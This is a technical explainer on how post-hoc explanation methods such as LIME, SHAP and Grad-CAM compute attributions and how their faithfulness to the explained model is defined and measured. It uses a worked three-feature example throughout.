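# Faithfulness of post-hoc explanations: how LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM are tested against the models they explain

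## What LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM compute

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's output that a separate procedure produces after the model has been trained. Demand for these explanations grew with deep neural networks and large ensembles of decision trees, which often predict better than simple models but are too complex to read like a short formula. LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM are among the best-known procedures. Each takes a trained model and a single input, and returns numbers meant to show which parts of the input led to the output. The explanation is faithful to the extent that those numbers describe what the model does. The three procedures compute quite different things, so judging their faithfulness requires knowing what each one's numbers are.

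LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM explain a model score, which is usually the probability of the predicted class or the raw score (the logit) from which the model derives that probability. A feature is one part of the input that can receive importance, such as a table column, a word, a pixel or a region of an image. An attribution is a list of importance values for one prediction, with one value for each feature. A positive value means that the feature raised the score, and a negative value means that it lowered the score. For images, people usually draw the attribution as a heatmap, called a saliency map.

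In *Why Should I Trust You?*, the paper that introduced LIME, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained a text classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it got 94% of held-out posts right. LIME's attribution for one post put the weight on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. If the classifier was in fact relying on those words, LIME had helped uncover an accident of the dataset that made the classifier look accurate, and its developers could now fix the data.

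### LIME

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) describes a model's behaviour near one input rather than the whole model. It uses a surrogate, which is a simple model, usually linear, that imitates the original near that input. "Model-agnostic" means that LIME only sends inputs to the model and reads the scores, without using the model's internals.

The procedure starts from interpretable features that can be on or off. For a document these are the words in it. For a photograph they are superpixels, contiguous patches of similar colour. The model itself may work on single pixels or on numerical codes for words, so LIME's features need not be the model's own. The input under explanation, $x$, has every feature on. LIME makes many altered copies of it by switching random subsets of features off, which in practice means deleting words or greying out patches, and runs the model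 on every copy. Copies that still resemble the original get a high weight, and copies that have lost most of their features get a low one. LIME then looks for the linear model $g$ that minimizes the weighted squared loss

$$\mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)=\sum_{z,z'}\pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z)-g(z')\big)^2,\qquad \pi_x(z)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

Here $z'$ is the string of ones and zeros for an altered copy, $z$ is the copy as the model receives it, and $f(z)$ is the model's score. $D$ is a distance between the copy and the original, and the kernel width $\sigma$ sets how fast the weight falls off with that distance. A fit with hundreds of coefficients would be no easier to read than the model, so Ribeiro and colleagues first pick $K$ features with a lasso regression (a linear fit that pushes weak coefficients to zero) and then refit on only those. The $K$ coefficients are the attribution.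 With 5,000 copies on a laptop, explaining a forest of 1,000 decision trees took under three seconds. Explaining a prediction of Google's Inception image network took about ten minutes.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge two limits of LIME. The presence or absence of image patches cannot explain why a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". If the model is highly non-linear even close to $x$, there may also be no linear surrogate that fits. They suggest measuring the surrogate's fit on the altered copies and showing the result to the user.

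LIME also leaves many choices to the implementer. *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) describes the defaults of the image version. The software makes 1,000 copies of the image, switches each patch off with probability one half, and fills the gap with the patch's own mean colour. A typical copy therefore loses about half its patches, so the samples are "local" only in a rather loose sense. The software sets the kernel width to 0.25 and fits the coefficients by ridge regression, which shrinks them all a little, instead of using the original paper's lasso step. The user typically sees the five patches with the largest positive coefficients.

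The kernel width is the most troublesome of these settings. Gaudel and colleagues (2022), in *s-LIME*, explained a random forest's prediction on a standard wine dataset. Changing the width from the default of 0.75 to 100 rearranged the ranking of the features, and a width of 0.1 made every coefficient zero. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) show in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* that a coefficient can even change sign as the width varies, so the same feature appears to support the prediction at one width and oppose it at another. They recommend a large width, but a very large one gives all copies the same weight, so the explanation is barely local.

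### SHAP

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is based on a rule from game theory that Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a joint venture among players who contributed unequally. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) applies the rule to models, treating the features as the players and the model score as the proceeds.

Start with every feature absent and add the features one at a time, in some order, until the full input is back. Each time, credit the feature that has just arrived with the change in the score. The credit depends on the order, because a feature that arrives late may find that others have already done its work. SHAP therefore averages over all possible orders. Write $F$ for the set of all features and $v(S)$ for the score when only the features in $S$ are present. The value of feature $i$ is then

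$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big].$$

The bracket is the marginal effect of $i$, the change in score when $i$ joins the set $S$. The fraction in front is the share of orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. In any order, the changes add up to the difference between the full score and the score with nothing present, so their averages do too. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy.

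They also prove a uniqueness result, which accounts for much of SHAP's standing. Among all attributions that take the form of a linear function of on/off features, only the Shapley values satisfy local accuracy and two further conditions. The first is that a feature missing from the input gets zero. The second, consistency, is that if the model changes so that a feature's marginal effect grows or stays the same in every context, its attribution must not fall. LIME's surrogate has the same linear form, but its designers chose the weights by judgement, and with those weights it can violate local accuracy, consistency or both.

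The theorem specifies how to average but leaves $v(S)$ to be defined. Most models cannot accept an input with missing features, so somebody has to decide what replaces them. Lundberg and Lee define $v(S)$ as the model's expected score given the values of the features in $S$. In practice, they simplify this by treating the features as independent, which lets the software fill the gaps with values from other examples in the data.

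Cost is the other difficulty. With $d$ features there are $2^d$ subsets, and Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of these methods, put the practical ceiling for exact calculation at about 20 features, or roughly a million subsets. For tree ensembles a method named TreeSHAP exploits the structure of the trees to get exact values in reasonable time. For other models the general-purpose tool is Kernel SHAP, which is LIME's regression with different weights. A copy with $|z'|$ of its $M$ features switched on gets the weight

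$$\pi(z')=\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|z'|}\,|z'|\,(M-|z'|)}.$$

Kernel SHAP's weight is infinite for the full input and for the empty one, which forces the surrogate to match the model exactly at both. If the regression uses this weighting and includes every subset, its coefficients are the Shapley values. In practice, Kernel SHAP samples some of the subsets and estimates the values.

### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM (Gradient-weighted Class Activation Mapping) computes a heatmap from the model's internal values, without removing parts of the input or fitting another model. It works only on convolutional networks, which pass small learned filters across an image in successive layers. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that records how strongly the filter responded at each position. Feature maps are part of the model, unlike the features discussed above, which are parts of the input. *Grad-CAM*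 (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) uses the last convolutional layer because filters that deep in the network tend to respond to things like parts of objects, and their feature maps still record where those things are. The fully connected layers that follow lose this location information.

Let $A^k$ be the $k$-th feature map in the layer, $A^k_{ij}$ its value at row $i$ and column $j$, and $y^c$ the logit of class $c$. The gradient $\partial y^c/\partial A^k_{ij}$ is the rate at which the logit would change with a tiny increase in that one value. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over all $Z$ positions of the map to get a single weight for the map:

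$$\alpha^c_k=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}.$$

It then adds up the maps, each multiplied by its weight, and keeps the positive part:

$$L^c_{\text{Grad-CAM}}=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k\alpha^c_k A^k\Big).$$

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Selvaraju and colleagues include it because they want regions that support class $c$, and negative regions probably belong to other objects in the picture. They found that without ReLU, the heatmap sometimes spread beyond the object. For VGG and AlexNet, the result is a 14 by 14 grid, which the software stretches to the size of the image. This stretching produces the smooth blobs in published heatmaps.

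Grad-CAM is appealing largely because it is fast. It takes one forward pass through the network and part of a backward pass. It can also explain a word in a caption or the answer to a question about a picture, because it only requires an output with a gradient.

How exactly Grad-CAM's heatmap accounts for the class score depends on the network. Some networks average each of their last feature maps to one number and feed those numbers directly into a linear classifier. In these networks, $\alpha^c_k$ is the classifier's weight for map $k$, and the heatmap before the ReLU is an exact breakdown of the class score by position, apart from any constant term. Most networks have more complicated processing after the last convolution, and for these Selvaraju and colleagues describe the weights as a "partial linearization" of the rest of the network. In these networks, averaging the gradient also discards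 where in a map it was large, which can produce errors on models whose basis for a prediction is known.

### Gradients, integrated gradients and occlusion

The plain gradient, the oldest kind of saliency map, is one of three simpler methods regularly used for comparison. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) takes the derivative of the class score with respect to every pixel, which needs a single backward pass, and displays its absolute value. For a colour image, it displays the largest absolute value across the colour channels at each pixel. In effect, the method approximates the network by a linear function at that image and shows the size of the coefficients.

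A gradient describes only tiny changes, so it is zero wherever the score has levelled off, even if the feature did a great deal to bring the score to that level. Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) propose in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, get round this with a reference input $x'$, for instance a black image. The method follows the straight line from the reference to the real input, adds up the gradient along the way, and multiplies by the distance that each feature has travelled:

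$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\big(x'+t(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt.$$

Integrated gradients, like Shapley values, add up to the difference between the model's scores for the input and the reference, but the two methods can divide that difference differently. For a model that returns the smaller of two numbers, with reference (0, 0) and input (1, 3), integrated gradients give all the credit to the first number because it alone limits the output along the line from the reference to the input. Shapley values split the credit evenly. Sundararajan and colleagues, who proposed integrated gradients, remark that "it seems somewhat subjective to prefer one result over the other".

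Occlusion, the most direct of these methods, removes one feature, leaves the rest in place, and records how far the score falls. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, moved a grey square across photographs and plotted the probability of the correct class for each position. When the square covered a Pomeranian's face, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply.

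### Three features, two answers

A model small enough to work through by hand shows how far these methods can part ways. It has three features, A, B and C, each present (1) or absent (0). The model scores 1 if A or B is present, having both earns nothing extra, and it adds 0.4 if C is present. The input to explain has all three, so the score is 1.4, and the reference is the input with all three absent, which scores 0. There are only eight possible inputs:

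| Features present | Model score |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| A | 1 |
| B | 1 |
| C | 0.4 |
| A, B | 1 |
| A, C | 1.4 |
| B, C | 1.4 |
| A, B, C | 1.4 |

Occlusion compares the last row with the three rows above it. Removing either A or B alone leaves the score at 1.4, because the other is enough. Removing C lowers it to 1. The attribution is therefore (0, 0, 0.4).

Each feature's Shapley value is its average contribution over the six orders in which the features can be added. C always adds 0.4. Whichever of A and B comes first adds 1, and the other adds nothing. A comes before B in three of the six orders, so A and B each average 0.5, and the attribution is (0.5, 0.5, 0.4). These values add up to the full score of 1.4, while the occlusion values add up to 0.4 and leave 1 point unattributed.

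A linear fit that gives all eight rows equal weight is LIME with a very wide kernel and no limit on the number of features. Garreau and Mardaoui show that in this case a feature's coefficient is twice the difference between the average score when the feature is present and the overall average. The overall average is 0.95. With A present the average is 1.2, so A's coefficient is 0.5, and B's is the same by symmetry. With C present the average is 1.15, so C's coefficient is 0.4. The fit therefore also gives (0.5, 0.5, 0.4), plus a constant of 0.25, although it is off by 0.25 from the true score on every row.

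None of this involves an arithmetical slip. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, place 26 explanation methods in one framework and show that occlusion, the equally weighted fit and the Shapley value are all weighted averages of the same marginal effects. A can join the other features in four situations, and the methods disagree only about how much each situation counts:

| Already present | Change when A joins | Weight in occlusion | Weight in the equal fit | Weight in Shapley |
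|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| B, C | 0 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/3 |

Occlusion puts all its weight on the last row, where B is already present and A adds nothing. The other two columns put half their weight on the rows without B, so they give 0.5. They agree only by coincidence. If any one of three features were enough to earn the point, Shapley would give each feature 1/3, while the equal fit would give each only 1/4.

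LIME with a narrower kernel gives more weight to the rows near the full input, so its results fall between those of wide-kernel LIME and occlusion. With the image software's default distance and width, and without the small ridge penalty, the fit for this model is about (0.23, 0.23, 0.39). This ranks C above A and B, whereas the wide kernel ranked it below them. As the width shrinks further, the coefficients for A and B approach zero, the value occlusion gives them.

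The gradient methods need a version of the model that accepts values between 0 and 1. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) uses such a network. Its output rises with the sum of two inputs and stays at 1 once the sum reaches 1. When both inputs are 1, setting either to 0 leaves the output unchanged, and both gradients are 0. With the 0.4 for C added, the plain gradient and occlusion both give (0, 0, 0.4). Integrated gradients give (0.5, 0.5, 0.4), because A and B each have a gradient of 1 over the first half of the line from the baseline to the input and 0 over the second half. This model has no feature maps, so Grad-CAM can't be applied to it. But if two feature maps fed a part of a network that had levelled off in this way, Grad-CAM would likewise give both a weight of 0.

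The choice of reference input affects the attribution as much as the choice of method does. If the reference already has B, the Shapley values become (0, 0, 0.4), because adding A no longer raises the output. Sarpong and Commey observe the same effect in a model that multiplies two numbers, and conclude that every attribution depends on assumptions.

Covert and colleagues argue for the Shapley value because removing features one at a time can give each feature in a related group almost no credit, as with A and B, even when the group as a whole matters a great deal. They grant that the choice may depend on the use. Occlusion is better for predicting what will happen if a single feature disappears, since its zeros for A and B correctly show that removing either one alone leaves the score unchanged. The Shapley value of 0.5 does not match the effect of any single change, since adding A changes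 the score by either 1 or 0.

Neither list shows the "or" relation between A and B, either. The values (0.5, 0.5, 0.4) would be equally correct for a model that adds 0.5 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.4 for C, where removing A would lower the output by 0.5. A model that ignores A and B and always starts from 1 would also have the values (0, 0, 0.4).

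## What it means for an explanation to be faithful

The three-feature model has two attributions for the same prediction, (0.5, 0.5, 0.4) and (0, 0, 0.4). Whether either one is faithful depends on how faithfulness is defined. The usual starting point is *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), which defines a faithful explanation as one that accurately represents the reasoning process behind a model's prediction. Other researchers use "correctness", "fidelity" or "descriptive accuracy" to mean roughly the same thing.

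### Faithful or merely convincing

Jacovi and Goldberg mainly want to separate faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. An explanation can have either one without the other. LIME's list of words for the atheism classifier looks absurd, but it is faithful if the classifier used those words. As an example of the opposite case, they point to systems that train a separate text generator on explanations written by people. The generator learns to write what a person would write, and nothing guarantees that its text matches the model's computation. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when the stakes are high. Their example is a judge who sees a model's prediction that someone will reoffend and believes the accompanying explanation shows how the model reached it.

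They therefore think tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement. People can't tell whether an explanation matches the model, because if they understood the model that well they wouldn't need the explanation. Human labels of the right answer don't help either, because they record what a model should predict, and an explanation also has to be faithful when the prediction is wrong.

Jacovi and Goldberg even rule out testing faithfulness by measuring whether explanations help people with a task. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would trust the nicer-looking explanations more and so make better decisions, although the highlighting would have nothing to do with how the model works.

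Functional evaluation scores explanations by computation alone. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, list it alongside two kinds of experiment with people, one with experts on the real task and one with lay people on a simplified task. They regard a computed score as a proxy for how well an explanation serves people, and think it most appropriate once human experiments have validated that type of explanation. In Jacovi and Goldberg's argument, computation instead measures how well an explanation matches the model, which they think people cannot judge.

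Both positions can be right, but then a high faithfulness score doesn't show that anyone will understand the model better. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested that link with 200 participants, who had to predict a simulated AI's decisions from highlighted stretches of a time series. The highlighting overlapped with the decisive stretch by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. People predicted less well at 70% and 55% than at 100%, but no worse at 55% than at 70%, and the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Even with fully correct highlighting, only some participants predicted well above chance.

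### Faithfulness among its neighbours

Faithfulness is only one of the things people want from an explanation. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, list twelve such properties and call this one "correctness". They reviewed 312 papers that introduced an explanation method and found that a third supported it only with individual examples that looked right, which are mostly evidence of plausibility.

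An explanation can satisfy most of the other properties while having little to do with the model. The table gives an easy way to do well on each. The methods for stability and completeness follow *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of 362 publications on evaluation.

| Property | What it requires | A cheap way to satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | People find the explanation reasonable | Outline the animal in every animal photograph |
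| Stability | Similar inputs get similar explanations | Give the same explanation for every input |
| Compactness | The explanation is short | Name one feature at random |
| Completeness | The explanation covers everything that drives the output | Highlight the whole image |

Some researchers use stability as a test of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg trace this to an assumption they found in the literature that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Under this assumption, a method that gives different explanations for similar inputs with similar outputs is unfaithful.

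The three-feature model is a counterexample. Removing B from the full input leaves the score at 1.4, but it changes occlusion's attribution from (0, 0, 0.4) to (1, 0, 0.4) and the Shapley values from (0.5, 0.5, 0.4) to (1, 0, 0.4). Both changes are correct, because A was dispensable while B was present and is now essential. Losing one of three features is a bigger change than the tiny perturbations in most stability tests, but a large network can also change abruptly between neighbouring inputs, and a faithful explanation has to change with it.

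Faithfulness is also separate from the model's own accuracy. If a heatmap for a bird photograph highlights the background, the model may be using the background, or the explanation method may have gone wrong. Dembinsky and colleagues point out that a person looking at the heatmap can't tell which. A heatmap that highlights the bird is just as ambiguous, since a flawed explanation of a flawed model could look the same. A faithful explanation can show which feature the model uses, but not that the feature belongs to the thing the model is supposed to detect. According to *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026), this is because the explanation draws only on the model, while the question is about the phenomenon.

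### Behaviour and mechanism

Jacovi and Goldberg use the term "reasoning process" in their definition and ask what a model's reasoning process would be. The two common answers are the way the score responds when the input changes (the behavioural reading) and the internal computation that produced the score (the mechanistic reading). The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) makes the same distinction between studying a model from pairs of inputs and outputs and studying it from its activations and parameters.

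Under the behavioural definition in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. LIME fits this definition well because its surrogate is fitted to predict the model's scores on altered copies of the input.

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) gives a mechanistic definition. It treats an explanation as a step-by-step algorithm, which is faithful to the extent that its intermediate values at each layer closely match the model's activations. Matching the model's outputs is not enough if the algorithms differ. An attribution has no intermediate values to compare with the activations, so this definition cannot be applied to it.

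In practice, tests of attributions nearly always check behaviour. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) rewrites eight prominent criteria in a common form, and all eight use only the model's scores on the original input and on altered inputs. The paper covers only criteria of that kind and leaves out tests that intervene on the model itself. Still, *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) also describes behavioural agreement as the typical aim of post-hoc methods.

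Two programs can behave identically but use different features in their calculations. Suppose both implement the three-feature model. The first checks for A and awards the point if A is present, checking for B only when A is missing. The second checks for B first and skips A whenever B is present. Both add 0.4 for C. They give identical scores on all eight inputs, so any method that uses only inputs and scores must give them the same attribution. But when all three features are present, the first program doesn't use B and the second doesn't use A, so (0.5, 0.5, 0.4) is wrong for both as a description of which features the calculation used.

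Real networks can produce the same outputs while working differently inside. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two small networks that take a pixel's coordinates and return its colour. One picture therefore shows a network's output for every possible input, and both networks produce the same picture of a skull. One network came from an open-ended evolutionary search and the other from conventional gradient training. Kumar and colleagues drew the output of every hidden neuron as a picture, and these pictures differed dramatically between the two networks. The evolved network came close to having one component for each regularity in the image, while the trained network had split the same information into redundant pieces and tangled them together.

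The difference shows up when someone changes the weights. Networks organised like the evolved one were much better at varying a single aspect of the picture. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the same disorder makes large models worse at generalising and at learning new things, though their evidence comes from toy networks. A behavioural explanation could describe the skull networks' outputs perfectly without revealing how the networks are organised or how they respond to changes in their weights.

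Sundararajan and colleagues think that attributions should satisfy implementation invariance, which means that two networks with equal outputs on all inputs always get identical attributions. They argue that attribution assigns credit for an output to the input features, and that this idea does not involve how the network is built. Training may also reach either of two sets of weights for the same function, depending on where it started, and they find it undesirable for the attribution to depend on which one it reaches.

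They illustrate the requirement with two small networks:

$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)-1-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big),\qquad g=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big).$$

The inner parts differ only when $x_1$ is below 1, where both networks return 0, so $f$ and $g$ always have the same output. For the input (3, 1) and the reference (0, 0), integrated gradients give attributions of (1.5, −0.5) for both. DeepLIFT, the method of Shrikumar and colleagues, passes differences from the reference back through the network layer by layer, and gives (1.5, −0.5) for $f$ but (2, −1) for $g$.

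Whether that counts against DeepLIFT depends on what faithfulness means. Jacovi and Goldberg found that many tests rely on a form of implementation invariance, because they assume that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. The programs that check A and B in different orders break that assumption if "reasoning process" means mechanism. Dembinsky and colleagues reject the demand for identical explanations for this reason. But an attribution is a list of input features and doesn't include the order of the checks. Sundararajan and colleagues' requirement therefore seems right for explaining what the output depends on. Understanding how the network arrives at the output requires a different kind of explanation, which good results on behavioural tests cannot replace.

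### Three claims in one list of numbers

The behavioural reading still doesn't determine what an attribution has to get right, which is why Shanklin and colleagues call faithfulness "incompletely specified". An attribution can be accurate only if it makes a definite claim, and a reader can take a list such as (0.5, 0.5, 0.4) as at least three different claims about the model.

An attribution could be read as a prediction of how the score will change. Occlusion's 0 for A is then right about removing A alone, and the Shapley value of 0.5 is wrong. If A and B are removed together, the two Shapley values correctly add up to the drop of 1, while occlusion wrongly predicts no drop. Some attributions can't be read this way. In most networks, the values in a Grad-CAM heatmap are not amounts of score, so they don't predict a drop of any particular size.

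A ranking is a weaker claim than a set of values, because only the order of the features has to be right. Multiplying every value by ten would turn the predictions into nonsense but leave the order unchanged. The Shapley values rank A and B above C, while occlusion ranks C first. Each order is right in one respect, since adding A to an empty input raises the score more than adding C, while removing C from the full input lowers it more than removing A.

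Many users look only at the top of the list, as with the five patches that LIME's image software typically displays. They treat those features as the set that matters, which can mean two things. The score may depend on the set, so that removing it does damage, or the set may be sufficient, so that keeping it alone preserves the score. A and B are the better set for a claim about dependence, because removing them lowers the score from 1.4 to 0.4, while removing A and C lowers it only to 1. A and C are the better set for a claim about sufficiency, because keeping only those two preserves the full 1.4, while keeping only A and B gives 1.

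### The dog, the cat and the airliner

An example from the Grad-CAM paper shows how easily these properties are confused. Selvaraju and colleagues took a photograph of a dog and a cat, for which the VGG-16 network gave a probability of 0.40 to "boxer" and 0.1 to "tiger cat". They then added noise that was too faint to notice and chosen to fool the network. The probability of "airliner" rose above 0.9999, while "boxer" fell to about $10^{-20}$ and "tiger cat" to less than $10^{-16}$. But the Grad-CAM maps for "boxer" and "tiger cat" on the altered image still highlighted the dog and the cat. Selvaraju and colleagues concluded that Grad-CAM is robust to adversarial noise.

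The maps are plausible, but whether they are faithful depends first on what they are supposed to explain. The network classified a picture of two pets as "airliner", and a map for "boxer" doesn't explain why. If the maps were supposed to explain that prediction, their robustness would be a fault, because the prediction had changed completely and the maps had not.

They could still be faithful to something narrower. Grad-CAM explains the logit of a class, and the network turns logits into probabilities by comparing them with one another. The logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities is the difference between their logits, which here comes to

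$$y^{\text{airliner}}-y^{\text{boxer}}=\ln\frac{0.9999}{1.1\times10^{-20}}\approx 46.$$

The probabilities don't show how the noise opened this gap. It may have only raised the logit for "airliner", leaving the one for "boxer" unchanged. The network's support for "boxer" would then be as strong as before, and an unchanged map could be correct. But if the noise greatly lowered the "boxer" logit, an unchanged map would miss the main change in the network.

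Readers can't tell whether a Grad-CAM map is faithful to the model by looking at it. The ReLU removes every region that counts against the class, and software usually scales the colours to the map's own maximum, so weak support can look as bright as strong support.

The missing evidence would be easy to collect by reading off the logits, then covering the dog in the altered image and checking whether the "boxer" logit falls more than when another patch is covered. Selvaraju and colleagues made a similar comparison elsewhere in the paper. Over 2,510 ordinary photographs, they measured how well each method's map agreed with an occlusion map. Grad-CAM's rank correlation was 0.254, compared with 0.168 to 0.220 for earlier methods. This is behavioural evidence of faithfulness, though a correlation of 0.254 is fairly weak.

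The airliner test checked only whether Grad-CAM highlighted the right animal. A dog detector with no connection to VGG-16 would have passed too. The result is good evidence that Grad-CAM's maps are stable and plausible under this kind of noise, but it doesn't show whether they are faithful to the model.

### Degrees of faithfulness

Selvaraju and colleagues also say that a fully faithful explanation would arguably be the entire description of the model, which for a deep network is no use to a reader. They think explanations typically become harder to interpret as they become more faithful.

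Jacovi and Goldberg argue more generally that an explanation approximates the model, so it leaves information out and must diverge from the model on some inputs. Researchers have found such inputs for method after method, each time concluding that the method is not faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg consider this unproductive, because a strictly faithful explanation is a "unicorn" that nobody is likely to find.

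The three-feature model is enough to show the problem. Suppose each feature is given a number, and the drop in score from removing any set of features is predicted by adding their numbers. Removing A alone doesn't change the score, so A must get 0, and so must B. The predicted drop from removing both is then 0, but the true drop is 1, so no method can produce three numbers that predict every removal correctly. Jacovi and Goldberg note that tests of heatmaps assume that each part of the input contributes independently of the others, which isn't true of A and B. To get every removal right, a reader needs the table of eight scores or the rule behind it, which is the model itself.

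This argument only works if a faithful explanation has to be complete. For example, "Removing C lowers the score by 0.4" is true of every input that contains C, and it is much shorter than the model. Nauta and colleagues separate correctness ("nothing but the truth") from completeness ("the whole truth"). Dembinsky and colleagues combine the two under fidelity, because an explanation that omits a key feature misrepresents the model. This is reasonable for attributions, since they give every feature a number and most readers will take a zero to mean that the feature didn't matter.

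Jacovi and Goldberg propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree and asking whether a method is faithful enough to be useful. The answer could vary with the task and the region of the input space. For example, a method might be faithful enough for judging the sentiment of film reviews but not for answering questions. They left the field to work out exactly how to measure this. Gauderis and colleagues propose fixing the amount of error a user will tolerate and then looking for the simplest explanation that stays within it. The user also has to decide how to measure the error and whether to measure it only on naturally occurring inputs or also, for instance, on deliberately altered ones. The attribution (0.5, 0.5, 0.4) has an error of 0.5 for removing A and zero for removing A and B together, so its overall error depends on how much weight each removal gets.

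## Whether importance values predict how the model responds

Any measure of an attribution's accuracy requires first choosing which sets of features to remove. Three common measures work roughly by adding up the values of the features in a set, removing those features, running the model again, and comparing the drop in score with the sum. These measures can rank the same two attributions differently, and the ranking from a single measure can reverse when different sets of features are removed.

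### Local fit, infidelity and faithfulness correlation

LIME's surrogate already predicts a score for every altered copy of the input, so the natural check is how close those predictions come. The usual measure of this local fit is the weighted $R^2$, which compares the surrogate's squared error with the error of guessing the average score every time:

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_i \pi_i\,\big(f(z_i)-g(z'_i)\big)^2}{\sum_i \pi_i\,\big(f(z_i)-\bar f\,\big)^2}.$$

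The weights $\pi_i$ are the ones LIME uses, and $\bar f$ is the weighted average score. A value of 1 means the surrogate matches the model on every copy, and 0 means it does no better than predicting $\bar f$ for every copy.

For the three-feature model, the equally weighted fit is off by 0.25 on each of the eight inputs, so its squared errors add up to 0.5. The squared deviations of the scores from their average of 0.95 add up to 1.82. The R² is therefore 1 − 0.5/1.82, or about 0.73.

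With the narrower default kernel of LIME's image software, the surrogate's typical error shrinks from 0.25 to about 0.19, but $R^2$ also falls, to about 0.51. The model's scores vary less for copies close to the full input, so the surrogate has less variation to account for. Comparing $R^2$ across kernel widths can therefore mislead. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) note in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* that, as far as they know, LIME's implementations don't set any copies aside for testing. A surrogate can therefore overfit a small sample, and an $R^2$ computed on the same copies wouldn't reveal this.

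Infidelity works for any attribution, with or without a surrogate. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, define it as the average squared gap between the predicted and the actual change in score:

$$\mathrm{INFD}(\phi)=\mathbb{E}_{I}\Big[\big(I^{\top}\phi-[f(x)-f(x-I)]\big)^2\Big].$$

Here $\phi$ is the attribution and $I$ is a random change to the input, drawn from a distribution that the evaluator chooses. With on/off features, $I$ has a 1 for each feature to remove and a 0 for the rest, so $I^{\top}\phi$ is just the sum of the removed features' values. (With other features, $\phi$ has to be in units of score per unit of change.) Lower is better. The three-feature model allows seven removals:

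| Features removed | Actual drop | Sum under (0, 0, 0.4) | Sum under (0.5, 0.5, 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| A, B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A, C | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| B, C | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| A, B, C | 1.4 | 0.4 | 1.4 |

If the evaluator removes one feature at a time, only the top three rows count. Occlusion's values (0, 0, 0.4) match all three, so their infidelity is 0. The Shapley values are off by 0.5 for A and for B, so their infidelity is (0.25 + 0.25 + 0)/3, or 0.167. Over all seven rows, the Shapley values have the lower infidelity. They are off by 0.5 on four rows, which gives 1/7, or 0.143. Occlusion's values are off by 1 on the two rows where A and B are both removed, which gives 2/7, or 0.286.

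The attribution (0.375, 0.375, 0.275) has an infidelity of 0.089 over the seven removals, which is lower than either of these two and the lowest possible. Its value for C is wrong, even though C is the only feature whose removal always lowers the output by the same amount, 0.4. The lower value for C offsets errors on A and B in other rows, so a lower infidelity doesn't mean that each value is closer to the truth.

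Yeh and colleagues prove that several methods minimize infidelity for some choice of the perturbation $I$. The plain gradient does so for tiny changes to one feature, occlusion for removing one feature at a time, and the Shapley values for removing subsets of features with Kernel SHAP's weights. How methods rank on infidelity therefore depends partly on which perturbation the evaluator picked. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, they removed random squares and measured an infidelity of 16.03 for integrated gradients and 5.78 for Kernel SHAP. An attribution they computed to minimize infidelity under these removals scored 2.27. When they switched to SHAP's perturbations, SHAP had the lowest infidelity.

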